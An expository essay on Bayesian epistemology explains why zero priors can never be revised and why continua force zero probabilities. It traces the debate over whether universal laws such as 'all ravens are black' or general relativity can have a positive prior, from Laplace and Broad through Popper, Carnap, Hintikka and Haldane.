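# Zero and One as Probabilities over Infinitely Many Hypotheses, and Whether General Relativity Can Have a Nonzero Prior

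## Why a zero prior can never be revised, and why infinite sets force zeros

Bayesian epistemology studies how strongly people should believe things and how evidence should change those beliefs. It represents each degree of belief, or credence, as a number from 0 to 1. Credences should obey the axioms of probability and change in response to evidence by a rule that goes back to a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes. Statisticians use the same rules to estimate quantities, and philosophers of science use them to explain why an observation supports a theory.

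*Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a standard example from physics. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravitation, entails that the Sun bends passing light. Arthur Eddington's two expeditions observed this bending during the eclipse of 29 May 1919. The result surprised physicists, who took it as strong confirmation of the theory. In Bayesian terms, credence in the theory ought to rise steeply because the theory entailed something otherwise improbable, but the entry adds the condition "unless it is zero to begin with".

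The proviso matters because hypotheses that aren't absurd can also have probability zero. Rival laws of gravitation can differ by arbitrarily small amounts in an exponent or a constant, so they form a continuum, and almost every exact hypothesis in a continuum must have probability zero. Whether the equations of general relativity can still have a positive prior probability, and exactly which statement would have it, depends on where the zeros come from.

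### Bayes' rule and the permanence of zero

A stranger has three coins, two of them fair and one with heads on both sides. The stranger picks one at random, tosses it three times and gets three heads. Let H be the hypothesis that it is the two-headed coin and E the evidence of three heads. Before the tosses H has a credence of 1/3, its prior. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the evidence: 1 for the two-headed coin, 1/8 for a fair one. Bayes' rule combines these into the posterior, the credence in H after the evidence:

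$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not-}H)\,P(\text{not-}H)} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac13}{1 \times \tfrac13 + \tfrac18 \times \tfrac23} = \frac45$$

A second observer is convinced that the stranger never carries trick coins and so gives H a prior of 0. The numerator is then 0, and so is the posterior. Even after 300 heads in a row, the second observer would still believe that the coin was fair and that the run, which had a chance of 1 in 2^300, was luck.

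"H and E" can never be more probable than H alone, so if P(H) is 0, then P(H and E) is also 0. The probability of H after learning E is P(H and E) divided by P(E), which is 0 whenever P(E) is positive. A prior of 1 is just as fixed, because the negation of H then has a prior of 0. *Humility and Complexity* (Greco, 2025) quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who thought this was enough to make such a starting point unreasonable, because someone who began there "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions" whatever the evidence. If P(E) is 0, the rule gives 0 divided by 0, and updating requires other tools.

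Ordinary updating treats the evidence as certain, and one might hope that a gentler rule would be gentler on zeros as well. Richard Jeffrey devised one for experiences that make a proposition more probable without settling it. In his example a gambler looks at a dark sky and grows more confident, though not sure, that the racecourse will be muddy; this raises her credence that Mudrunner, a horse that runs well in mud, will win. Suppose experience shifts her credences in some mutually exclusive and exhaustive propositions E₁, E₂ and so on from P(Eᵢ) to Q(Eᵢ). Her new credence in any proposition A should then be

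$$Q(A) = \sum_i P(A \mid E_i)\,Q(E_i)$$

If the gambler had been certain that Mudrunner was not running, her credence in a win would be 0 given mud and 0 given a dry course, so the weighted average that Jeffrey's rule takes would also be 0. The rule can keep a person from creating new zeros, because no evidence has to reach credence 1, but it cannot raise an existing zero. If experience raised the credence of an Eᵢ that itself started at zero, the formula would require a credence conditional on a proposition of probability zero, which the usual ratio leaves undefined.

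### Log-odds, and the case against 0 and 1

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. A proposition with probability P has odds P/(1 − P), and its posterior odds are its prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the proposition is true divided by the probability of the evidence if it is false. The prior odds that the stranger's coin is two-headed are 1:2, and the Bayes factor for three heads is 8, so the posterior odds are 4:1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds), the two-headed hypothesis starts at about −3, each head adds about 3, and three heads bring it to about 6.

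| Probability | Odds | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| 0.0001 | 1 : 9,999 | −40 |
| 0.5 | 1 : 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 : 1 | 6 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 : 1 | 40 |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 : 1 | 50 |
| 1 | ∞ | +∞ |

In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Yudkowsky (2008) used this scale to argue that 0 and 1 should not count as probabilities. On the ordinary scale, 0.9999 and 0.99999 are much closer together than 0.502 and 0.503. In decibels, the first pair are 10 apart and the second pair less than 0.02. Distance in decibels measures the evidence needed to move from one credence to the other, and by that measure 0 and 1 are infinitely far away. Odds and log-odds represent uncertainty as faithfully as probabilities do, and since plus and minus infinity are not real numbers, Yudkowsky proposed treating 0 and 1 the same way. In the companion essay *Infinite Certainty*, he also raised the practical worry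 of never being able to change one's mind, quoting Rafal Smigrodski's remark about assigning a probability of 1 that "I can never undo it".

If every likelihood is above 0, finite evidence never produces certainty. In the example of the stranger's coin, a single tail takes the two-headed hypothesis to minus infinity only because the model gives a tail a likelihood of exactly 0 on that hypothesis. A real observer might have misread the coin. The physicist Sean Carroll, also quoted by Greco, argues more generally that no datum in science is absolutely impossible to obtain, whatever the truth is, because every experiment can go wrong.

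The proposal has trouble with addition. The probability axioms are that no probability is negative, that the whole space of possibilities has probability 1, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive propositions add. Easwaran (2014) derives a zero from the last axiom alone. "p or a contradiction" is the same proposition as p, so P(p) = P(p) + P(contradiction), and P(contradiction) must be 0. The choice of 1 is partly a convention of scale, and 100 would do as well, but some number has to represent the total, because a credence of one sixth is a sixth of that total. This is harder to see in log-odds because odds do not add. Yudkowsky himself notes that each face of a die has odds of 0.2, but the odds of rolling one of four faces are 2, not four times 0.2.

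Yudkowsky answers that real dice never have a complete list of outcomes. The die might land on its edge, or a meteor might strike it. One could add an item for everything one has not thought of, which philosophers of science call a catch-all, but this completes the list, and the probabilities again add up to 1. Yudkowsky sees this and would prefer a theory without that total. A commenter on the essay sketched one that kept additivity but dropped the proposition that is true in every case, and found that Bayes' theorem stopped working. Conditioning on E means rescaling the probabilities so that E has probability 1, which is impossible in a theory that excludes 1 as a probability.

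Another reply, in the discussion thread *SEQ RERUN: 0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2011), starts from E. T. Jaynes, the physicist whose use of log-odds Yudkowsky had recommended. Jaynes writes in his textbook that the probability of B, given A and given that A implies B, is 1. Probabilities are relative to a state of information, and any proposition entailed by that information has probability 1, as happens whenever someone works out the consequences of a supposition. The same commenter grants Yudkowsky's point for claims that are not theorems, judged against a person's whole state of information, and this seems right. Yudkowsky's essay fails as a proposal about the mathematics, and its advice about what to be certain of in the world restates a rule that statisticians already had.

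Cromwell's rule is to avoid priors of 0 and 1 except for statements that are logically true or false, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley recommended giving even the idea that the moon is made of green cheese a small probability, perhaps one in a million, because someone who gave it zero would remain unconvinced even if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

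Yudkowsky and Lindley disagree about the exception for logic, and the fallibility of human reasoners gives Yudkowsky some support. The philosopher David Christensen imagines someone who has never made a mistake in balancing a checkbook. He argues that even this record doesn't justify certainty that a mistake is impossible, so certainty about the result of a calculation looks irrational too. But the probability axioms give every logical truth a credence of 1, so a person who doubts her own arithmetic already violates them. The disagreement can be left open for general relativity, because nobody thinks the theory is true or false by logic alone.

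### Possible, and still zero

So far, statements have had probability zero for one of two reasons. A contradiction has probability zero because it is true in no possibility. The two-headed hypothesis has probability zero after a tail because the evidence, taken at face value, has removed every possibility in which it was true. Both cases fit the correspondence between induction and logic that Rathmanner and Hutter draw in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), where 0 means false, 1 means true, and the numbers in between are for statements true in some models and false in others. A third kind of zero, given to a statement that could still be true, does not fit. On the standard view, as *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* describes it, probability zero is not the same as impossibility.

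The textbook case is a coin of unknown bias, where the bias is the chance of heads on a toss. An agent spreads her credence evenly over all biases from 0 to 1, so her credence that the bias lies between a and b is b − a. For example, her credence that it lies between 0.45 and 0.55 is 0.1. Her credence that the coin is exactly fair is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, even though she has no evidence against a fair coin and the coin must have some exact bias. We will call a non-empty set of possibilities with probability zero a null hypothesis set (the name has nothing to do with the "null hypothesis" of significance tests). Under her prior, every exact value of the bias, including 0.5, forms such a set.

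Her prior is a density, a curve over the possible biases in which the area under a stretch of the curve gives the probability of that stretch. A single point has no width, so the area above it, and hence its probability, is 0. Suppose that 1,000 tosses give exactly 500 heads. The probability of this result is about 0.025 if the coin is fair and 1/1,001 when averaged over all biases, a ratio of about 25. The height of the first agent's curve at 0.5 rises from 1 to about 25, and her credence in a bias between 0.45 and 0.55 rises from 0.1 to more than 0.99, but her credence in exactly 0.5 is still 0. A second agent starts with half her credence on exactly 0.5, as a point mass (positive probability on a single value), and spreads the other half evenly over all biases. The same factor of 25 multiplies her prior odds of 1:1, so she ends with a credence of about 96 per cent that the coin is exactly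 fair.

Both agents had the same evidence. The first will predict future tosses very well, which is enough for many purposes, but she can never come to believe the exact statement, and scientific laws are usually exact statements. Whether the second agent was justified in assigning her point mass is a separate question, which comes up again with universal laws such as "all ravens are black".

### How many hypotheses can have a positive probability

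No prior with real-valued credences can give every exact bias a positive probability, even if it spreads probability unevenly. In any set of mutually exclusive hypotheses, at most two can have a probability of at least 1/2, because three would add up to more than 1. In general, at most n can have a probability of at least 1/n, because n + 1 of them would add up to at least (n + 1)/n. Every positive real number, however small, is at least 1/n for some whole number n. So one can list all the hypotheses that have positive probability by starting with any that have probability 1, then adding those with at least 1/2, then those with at least 1/3, and so on. Each stage adds finitely many hypotheses, and every hypothesis with positive probability appears at some stage.

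A set is countable if its members can be numbered off in this way, first, second, third, without leaving any out. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not countable. Any prior over the exact biases of a coin therefore gives probability zero to all but countably many of them. The even spread gives zero to every bias, though other priors can give positive probability to countably many. The only step open to challenge is the one about positive real numbers, and the usual challenge is to allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than every 1/n.

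Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay raised the case of a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, where each value has probability zero but one of them must come up. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who is not sure that all their probability-zero events are impossible should stop giving them probability zero. Nobody can follow that advice over an uncountable set with real-valued credences. His position is consistent only if combined with his statement in the same thread that he is an "infinite set atheist". A reader who accepts the continuum of biases must also accept zeros of the third sort.

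An infinite set of hypotheses does not by itself force any prior to be zero. If the hypotheses are in a numbered list and the first has a prior of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the priors add up to 1 and none of them is zero. The fiftieth hypothesis starts with less than one chance in a quadrillion, or about −150 decibels, but fifty independent observations that each favour it by a factor of 2 bring it to even odds. No number of observations can raise a prior of zero. The priors do have to be unequal, because if every hypothesis on an infinite list had the same positive prior, however small, some finite number of them would add up to more than 1.

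Adding up infinitely many weights in this way relies on countable additivity, an axiom stronger than ordinary addition. Under this axiom, the probability of a countable union of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. Howson (2024), in *Beyond Finite Additivity*, describes an equivalent axiom of Andrey Kolmogorov's as central to modern mathematical probability, but the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti rejected countable additivity because it rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. If countable additivity holds, a countable union of disjoint events that each have probability zero also has probability zero. The fractions between 0 and 1 are countable, so the agent with the even spread gives probability zero to the claim that the bias is a ratio of whole numbers. The axiom can't extend to uncountable unions, because all the exact biases together would then have probability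 0 instead of 1.

### Regularity

Regularity requires every possible proposition to have a probability above zero. It goes further than Cromwell's rule as a working statistician would use it, because it covers every exact value of every quantity. The main argument for it is Lewis's complaint about stubbornness. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony gave another in 1955, based on bets. An agent with zero credence that a coin is exactly fair should be willing, by her own credences, to promise to pay a hundred dollars if it is, and to ask nothing in return. She cannot gain from the promise and might lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions how bad this is, since she faces no sure loss, and finds nothing incoherent in spreading her credence evenly over the coin's possible biases.

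One compromise is to rank "the coin is exactly fair" above a contradiction while giving both probability 0. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, examines several proposals for such a ranking and offers a counterexample to them all. Even a successful ranking would not solve the problem of learning, because evidence that has positive probability would still leave the hypothesis that the coin is fair at probability 0.

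Greco objects to regularity, the requirement to give every coherent hypothesis a positive probability, for reasons unrelated to infinity. A person who follows it has to spread her credence over an enormous space that includes even the hypothesis that she is a brain in a vat, and the computer scientist George Cooper proved in 1990 that exact Bayesian updating is intractable in general. Greco proposes instead that people first pick a small set of possibilities worth considering, being open-minded about which ones to include, and only then reason with probabilities. This is persuasive about human beings, but it leaves the question about general relativity open, since someone still has to decide whether to include the exact theory in the small set and what probability to give it.

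The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2019) argues that only propositions people can describe matter, and he proves that a regular prior over these always exists. There may be uncountably many propositions, but only countably many can be described, because a description is a finite string of symbols. The proof lists the describable propositions that are true in at least one possibility and chooses, for each, one possibility in which it is true. The first chosen possibility gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. The probability of any proposition is the total weight of the chosen possibilities in which it is true. Every proposition on the list then has a positive probability, and the assignment is countably additive. The list includes "the coin is exactly fair", and any bias with probability zero is one that nobody could describe.

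The list also includes every consistent physical theory that can be written down, and the conjunction of each theory with any describable evidence compatible with it. No such evidence could therefore reduce the theory's credence to zero. The axioms thus permit a positive prior for exact equations, but they do not fix its size, because the order of the list and the weights can be chosen freely. The proof works equally well whether general relativity is listed first or trillionth. Ranking equations by length is one attempt to remove that freedom.

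## Are all ravens black? The zero probability of universal laws

"All ravens are black" is a standard example of a universal law. It covers every raven that has ever lived or will live, yet people believe it after seeing a tiny fraction of them. In the oldest Bayesian model, due to Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace, the law starts with probability zero, and observing black ravens can never raise that probability. Some philosophers concluded that laws never become probable, and others that the model has the wrong prior.

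### An urn with a uniform prior

The model treats ravens as balls that an observer draws at random from an urn, one so large that removing a few balls makes no difference. Some fraction θ of the balls is black. The observer spreads her credence evenly over all values of θ from 0 to 1, as the first agent in the coin example did with the bias. For a given θ, the probability of n black draws in a row is θⁿ. Averaging this over the uniform prior gives

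$$P(n \text{ black}) = \int_0^1 \theta^n\,d\theta = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The probability that the next ball is also black is the probability of n + 1 black draws divided by the probability of n:

$$P(\text{next black} \mid n \text{ black}) = \frac{1/(n+2)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 100 black ravens, it gives a probability of 101/102, or about 0.99, that the next one is black. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts Laplace's notorious example. Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the Sun would rise tomorrow.

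The observer also becomes confident that nearly all the balls are black. After n black draws her density is (n + 1)θⁿ, which piles up close to θ = 1, and the area above the stretch from 1 − ε to 1 is

$$P(\theta \ge 1-\varepsilon \mid n \text{ black}) = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^{n+1}$$

After 100 black draws, her credence that at least 95 per cent of the balls are black is 0.994. Her credence that at least 99 per cent are black is only 0.64, but 1,000 black draws would raise it to 0.99996. For any ε above zero, enough black draws bring the formula's value as close to 1 as we like. But "all the balls are black" corresponds to the single point θ = 1, where ε = 0 and the formula gives zero for every n.

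Because nobody can observe θ, Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, restates the law as a prediction that every further draw will be black. The restated law also has probability zero, because the probability that the next k draws are all black is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which falls towards zero as k grows. The formula gives odd results even for finite k. By this formula, someone who has seen 100 black ravens should give even odds that the next 101 will all be black. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, whom Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) quote in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, protested that such low confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

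### A finite number of ravens

There are only finitely many ravens, so perhaps the infinite urn is to blame. Broad (1918), in *On the Relation Between Induction and Probability*, worked out the finite case with counters in a bag. Suppose that the bag holds N counters and that the number of black ones, j, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to N, so that each possibility has a prior of 1/(N + 1). Someone draws n counters without putting any back, and all n are black. For a given j, the probability of this is

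$$\frac{j(j-1)\cdots(j-n+1)}{N(N-1)\cdots(N-n+1)}$$

Adding this up over all the values of j gives (N + 1)/(n + 1). Multiplying by the prior of 1/(N + 1) leaves 1/(n + 1), the same as for the infinite urn. The hypothesis that all N counters are black also has a prior of 1/(N + 1), and it gives the n black draws a probability of 1. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{all } N \text{ black} \mid n \text{ black}) = \frac{1/(N+1)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{N+1}$$

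With n = 100 and N = 1,000,000, this is 101/1,000,001, or about one chance in 9,900. An ornithologist would have to examine half a million ravens to reach even odds on the law, and 950,000 to reach 95 per cent. The probability that the next raven is black is still 101/102, because the rule of succession also holds for a finite population of any size.

Broad thought that the evidence for a law was weaker with real birds, crows in his example, than with counters. An observer can count the same crow twice, and crows may change colour as they age. Above all, nobody can observe future crows, and most people see only those of one region, just as Europeans once saw only white swans. Broad showed that an unrepresentative sample always lowers the probability of the law. If the observer could only ever have seen half of the million ravens, the 100 observations would provide no evidence about the other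 half. The probability of the law would then be at most 101/500,001 multiplied by 1/500,001, about one in 2.5 billion. Broad concluded that the laws of probability cannot justify belief in laws of nature without some further premise about the world, and he looked for one in the 1920 sequel.

Others had derived the result before Broad. According to Zabell, the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier published the finite rule of succession in 1799, and at least two others had rediscovered it by 1853. Broad's version had more influence because it provoked Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) report in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* that Jeffreys later called the result "preposterous" because it meant that nobody could ever be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples.

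Zabell traces this result to the prior. Seemingly neutral equal weights for every possible number of black counters give "all black" a prior of about one in a million when N is a million. Observing a hundred black ravens multiplies this by about 100, which is as much as one could reasonably expect, since the rival hypotheses also make many black ravens likely. The law's prior shrinks as N grows and is zero in the infinite urn.

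### Popper's argument

Karl Popper thought that zero was the right answer. In an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the book that made his name, Popper argued that every universal law has a logical probability of zero in an infinite universe. Logical probability is supposed to depend only on what a statement says, before any evidence comes in. The conclusion suited Popper's philosophy, in which scientists try to refute bold conjectures and have no need to show that they are probable. Langtry (1977), in *Popper on Induction and Independence*, sets out the argument in numbered lines, which come to this when the individuals are ravens:

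1. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to an infinite conjunction: raven 1 is black, and raven 2 is black, and so on. The probability of the law is the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer stretches of this conjunction.
2. Every instance has the same probability, p.
3. The instances are independent, so learning that some ravens are black does not change the probability that another one is.
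4. The first n instances together therefore have probability pⁿ.
5. As n grows, pⁿ tends to 0, unless p is exactly 1.
6. If p were 1 the law would be certain before anyone had looked at a raven, and no law about the world is. The probability of the law is therefore 0.

The limit in the first line is harmless. Popper needs only the fact that a conjunction is never more probable than a part of it, so the law's probability cannot exceed pⁿ for any n. There is also little wrong with giving equal probabilities to individuals known only by name. The urn with a uniform prior satisfies this condition too, because each draw has a probability of 1/2 of being black before any drawing starts.

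If the colors of ravens are independent and each raven has probability 1/2 of being black, then after a million black ravens the probability that the next one is black is still 1/2. Popper accepted this and inferred that there is no workable probabilistic principle of induction. But someone who assumes independence has already assumed that observed ravens are irrelevant to unobserved ones. Her conclusion that evidence can't support the law only restates that assumption and gives no one else a reason to share it.

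Without independence, the probability of the law is a product of changing factors: the probability that the first raven is black, times the probability that the second is black given that the first was, and so on. It is tempting to think that infinitely many factors below 1 must multiply to zero. Some such products do and others don't:

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac34 \times \tfrac45 \times \cdots = 0 \qquad\qquad \tfrac34 \times \tfrac89 \times \tfrac{15}{16} \times \tfrac{24}{25} \times \cdots = \tfrac12$$

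The factors on the left come from the rule of succession, and the first n of them multiply to 1/(n + 1), which approaches 0. The first n factors on the right multiply to (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which approaches 1/2 from above. The products have different limits because the factors on the right approach 1 faster. A product of positive factors below 1 stays above zero exactly when their shortfalls from 1 have a finite sum. The shortfalls on the left are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Those on the right are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and they add up to about 0.645. Unlike Popper's observer, the observer with the uniform prior learns from black ravens, but she learns too slowly for the law to have a positive probability.

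Langtry derives a contradiction from Popper's premises. "Raven 1 is not black" means the same as "every raven identical with raven 1 is not black", which has the form of a universal law. If we give all the ravens a second set of names, this law also becomes an infinite conjunction: if raven A is raven 1 then it is not black, if raven B is raven 1 then it is not black, and so on. Applying the same premises to this conjunction, Langtry finds that the probability that raven 1 is not black must be 0 or 1. It can't be 1, because then no raven would have any chance of being black, so it is 0. By symmetry it is 0 for every other raven, and taking the limit gives probability 0 for "some raven is not black". But by Popper's own argument, "all ravens are black" also has probability 0. A statement and its negation can't both have probability 0, so Langtry concludes that we must reject independence.

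This proof refutes independence as a principle about the instances of every universal statement. Popper could retreat to a narrower principle that covers colours and leaves out conditionals about identity. The narrower principle is consistent, because tosses of a coin that everyone knows to be fair satisfy all six lines. Independence also rules out learning from the start, and this simple objection is more damaging than the proof. Colin Howson's 1973 article *Must the Logical Probability of Laws be Zero?* had also argued that Popper had not shown that it must be.

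The dispute revived in 2006, when Contessa, in *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, identified three assumptions in Popper's main argument and argued that two are open to challenge as general claims. Rowbottom (2006) replied, in *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws*, that Popper was trying to show that a hypothesis's logical probability is not its degree of confirmation, rather than attacking Bayesians as such. Rowbottom also denies that the argument needs an infinite universe. He offers a version that requires only some universal laws to have probability zero on any finite evidence, and gives an example from Newtonian mechanics.

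Rowbottom's weaker premise is easy to grant if credences are real-valued, because they must then assign zero to nearly all the laws in a continuum. This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure every law's support by its probability, but it does not show that any particular law, such as "all ravens are black", must have probability zero.

### Carnap's zeros and Hintikka's way out

Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to make inductive reasoning as exact as deductive logic, did want black ravens to count in favour of the next one being black, and his systems still left laws at zero. For two colours treated alike, Carnap's rule for the next raven, after n ravens of which b were black, is

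$$P(\text{next black}) = \frac{b+\lambda/2}{n+\lambda}$$

*The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) explains that the number λ regulates how much the equal prior weights count. With a larger λ, a reasoner's probability stays near one half for longer. Setting λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule. As λ goes to infinity, the evidence stops counting and Popper's independence returns. With λ = 0, a single black raven makes the observer certain that the next will be black, which Hutter calls unacceptably overconfident. For every value in between, the probability that the next raven is black, after n black ravens, falls short of one by (λ/2)/(n + λ). These shortfalls shrink no faster than 1/n, so their sum is infinite and "all ravens are black" gets probability zero.

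Wagenmakers and colleagues trace the zero probability to an assumption that the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson had used before Carnap. Under this assumption, the probability that the next raven has a certain colour depends only on how many ravens have been seen and how many of them had that colour. Johnson's assumption implies a smooth density over the possible proportions of colours if there are at least three possible colours, every finite sequence of observations has positive probability, and predictions depend on the observations but not on their order. This density gives "100 per cent black" a probability of zero.

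In the 1960s and 1970s Jaakko Hintikka and other philosophers relaxed the assumption by letting the prediction also depend on how many different colours had turned up so far. If ravens might be black, white or brown, the prior can then be a mixture that divides credence among the three laws on which all ravens have one colour, the three combinations of two colours, and all three colours together. As long as every observed raven is black, "all ravens are black" has a positive probability. A white raven reduces it to zero, but "all ravens are black or white" can still gain support. Zabell later showed that the part of Johnson's assumption that excludes laws is easy to isolate and remove, using only what was known when Carnap was writing.

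The solution also works beyond colours. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) proves a general theorem for logical languages with a countable alphabet. A prior can confirm every universal hypothesis that has a suitable model exactly when it meets two conditions. It must give each universal statement the limiting probability of its instances, which is Popper's first line, and it must give every sentence with such a model a positive probability. Priors that meet both conditions exist, so a law can have a positive probability even when it is treated as an infinite conjunction, as Popper treated it.

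### What a positive prior guarantees

Wrinch and Jeffreys, in papers published between 1919 and 1923, answered Broad by giving the law a positive prior that does not shrink as the population grows. Jeffreys drew a consequence that needs no further assumption about the prior. Let L be a law with a positive prior, and let e₁, e₂ and so on be observations that L entails, such as "the first raven is black". The likelihood of L is 1 for all of them, so after n successes

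$$P(L \mid e_1 \ldots e_n) = \frac{P(L)}{P(e_1)\,P(e_2 \mid e_1)\cdots P(e_n \mid e_1 \ldots e_{n-1})}$$

The left side can never exceed 1, so the product in the denominator can never fall below P(L). If infinitely many of its factors were below 0.99, or any other threshold less than 1, the product would approach zero. The probabilities of a law's repeated successes must therefore approach 1 if the law has a positive prior. A law with a prior of one in a million can have at most 1,374 successes to which the observer gave a probability below 0.99, because 0.99 to the power 1,375 is less than one in a million. Hutter similarly proves that the shortfalls from 1 add up to at most the natural logarithm of 1/P(L), which is 13.8 for this prior.

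The argument guarantees that an observer becomes almost certain of each new success, but the law itself may remain less probable. A rival such as "the first million ravens are black and all later ones are white" predicts the first million successes just as well as the law does, though it will eventually fail if the law is true. Another rival might entail everything that anyone will ever observe and differ from the law only elsewhere. The ratio of the law's probability to this rival's then stays at its prior value. For ravens this is a philosophical worry, but rival equations for gravity often agree to within the accuracy of every available instrument.

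### Half the prior on "all black"

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote down the simplest concrete remedy in 1932. Put half of the prior as a point mass on "all black", and spread the other half evenly over θ, as before. The law gives n black draws a probability of 1, and the spread-out alternative gives them 1/(n + 1), so the Bayes factor in favour of the law is n + 1. The prior odds were 1:1, and the posterior odds are therefore n + 1 to 1:

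$$P(\text{all black} \mid n \text{ black}) = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Laplace had found this same expression for the probability that the next raven is black, but here it is the probability that every raven is black. After 100 black ravens, it is about 0.99. It is still about 0.99 for a population of a million, where Broad's prior gave one in 9,900. If the observer sees one white raven, the probability falls to zero, and she continues exactly as if she had started from the uniform prior.

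Averaging over the two halves gives a probability of 1 − 1/(n + 2)² that the next raven is black. Multiplying these probabilities for successive ravens gives the product above, which converges to 1/2. The table compares the three ways of assigning credence for an observer whose first ten ravens were all black.

| | Independent instances, p = 1/2 | Uniform prior | Half the prior on "all black" |
|---|---|---|---|
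| Probability, beforehand, that the first 10 are black | 1/1,024 | 1/11 | 6/11 |
| 11th raven is black | 1/2 | 11/12 | 143/144 |
| Next 11 ravens are all black | 1/2,048 | 1/2 | 23/24 |
| All ravens are black | 0 | 0 | 11/12 |

The method does not require a prior of exactly one half. If the law has prior k, Haldane's formula gives a posterior of (n + 1)k/(nk + 1) after n black ravens, which tends to 1 as n grows for any nonzero k. In the short run, k matters a good deal. After 100 black ravens, a prior of 1/2 rises to 0.99, a prior of 1/10 to 0.92, and a prior of 1/1,000 to only 0.09. The Bayes factor grows in proportion to the number of ravens, so an observer who starts with a thousandth of another's prior odds needs about a thousand times as many ravens to reach the same posterior.

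### Is the point mass arbitrary?

Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, objects that the point mass "solves the arithmetic but not the logic". Costa argues that its size is arbitrary, that the data can't supply it, and that the problem of induction has only moved from the conclusion to the prior. Costa is right that the data can't supply the size, because Bayes' rule needs a prior before it can use any observations of ravens.

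The observer's prior may be just as arbitrary without the point mass. Zabell points out that giving the law a prior of zero does not express ignorance, since it amounts to being certain that the law is false. Other priors also have as good a claim to neutrality as the uniform one. Hutter imagines an observer who sorts ravens into black, white and coloured, and spreads her credence evenly over all possible proportions of the three. Her density for the fraction θ of black ravens then falls linearly from 2 at θ = 0 to 0 at θ = 1. After seeing n ravens, all black, she gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 3) of being black, while the observer who sorts them into black and non-black gives (n + 1)/(n + 2). Both follow the principle of indifference, which tells people to treat alternatives as equally probable if they know of no reason to favour one. Mullins rejects that principle altogether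 in *Against Indifference*, and argues that without it scientific theories need not have zero probability.

Sometimes background knowledge fixes the weight, so the choice isn't arbitrary. Haldane's example was *Primula sinensis*, a primrose with twelve pairs of chromosomes. Two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes about 11 times out of 12. If they do, exactly half of the offspring should show new combinations of the two traits. If the genes share a chromosome, the rate can be anything from 0 to one half. Haldane therefore put a point mass of 11/12 on a rate of exactly one half and spread the remaining 1/12 over the lower rates. When 160 of 400 seedlings showed new combinations, the probability that the rate was exactly one half fell from 11/12 to 0.028, in a calculation that Etz and Wagenmakers reconstruct. So a large point mass doesn't protect a hypothesis from contrary evidence.

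Ravens come somewhere in between. We know from observing other birds that many species have a characteristic colour, which is a reason to take "all ravens are black" seriously before counting any ravens, but not a reason to choose a prior of 0.5 over 0.3. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, made much the same point in 1847. He held that the rule of succession gave only minimum probabilities for someone with no other information, and that long experience of nature following uniform laws could raise them. But that experience consists of earlier inductions, which needed priors of their own, so there is always some prior that no observation has supplied.

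The other half of the mixture also involves a choice. If an observer who doubts the law still expects most ravens to be black, her alternative predicts black ravens nearly as well as the law does, so seeing them favours the law less. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a family of such alternatives with a parameter α, where α = 1 is the uniform spread and larger values favour high fractions of black. After n black ravens, the Bayes factor for the law is n/α + 1, so 100 black ravens favour the law by a factor of 11 when α = 10, compared with 101 when α = 1.

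Another question is which exact statements should receive a point mass. "No ravens are black" is a candidate because it has the same form as "all ravens are black", and coins and dice suggest 1/2 and 1/6 as further special values of θ. Hutter extends this to every value of θ that a computer program can specify, giving each a positive prior, which is one route to the universal prior.

### Settling for almost all

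Someone who dislikes all these choices can give up the exact law and believe only that almost all ravens are black, which the uniform prior already supports. In 1838, De Morgan held that no finite experience gives any probability to the claim that the future will agree with the past for all time. On this view, the intuition that laws become probable is wrong. Giving up the exact law makes little difference to predictions about the next few ravens. Hutter calls this option "not unreasonable" but unattractive.

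The drawbacks appear when people use the law. "At least 95 per cent of ravens are black" allows 50,000 exceptions among a million ravens, and they could all be in one valley. One white raven would refute the exact law but would hardly count against the approximate one. The approximate claim also stops being probable when its threshold is raised close to 100 per cent. After 100 black ravens, the uniform prior gives 0.994 to "at least 95 per cent" but only about 0.01 to "at least 99.99 per cent". With the point mass, a credence of 0.99 in the exact law guarantees a credence of at least 0.99 for every such threshold.

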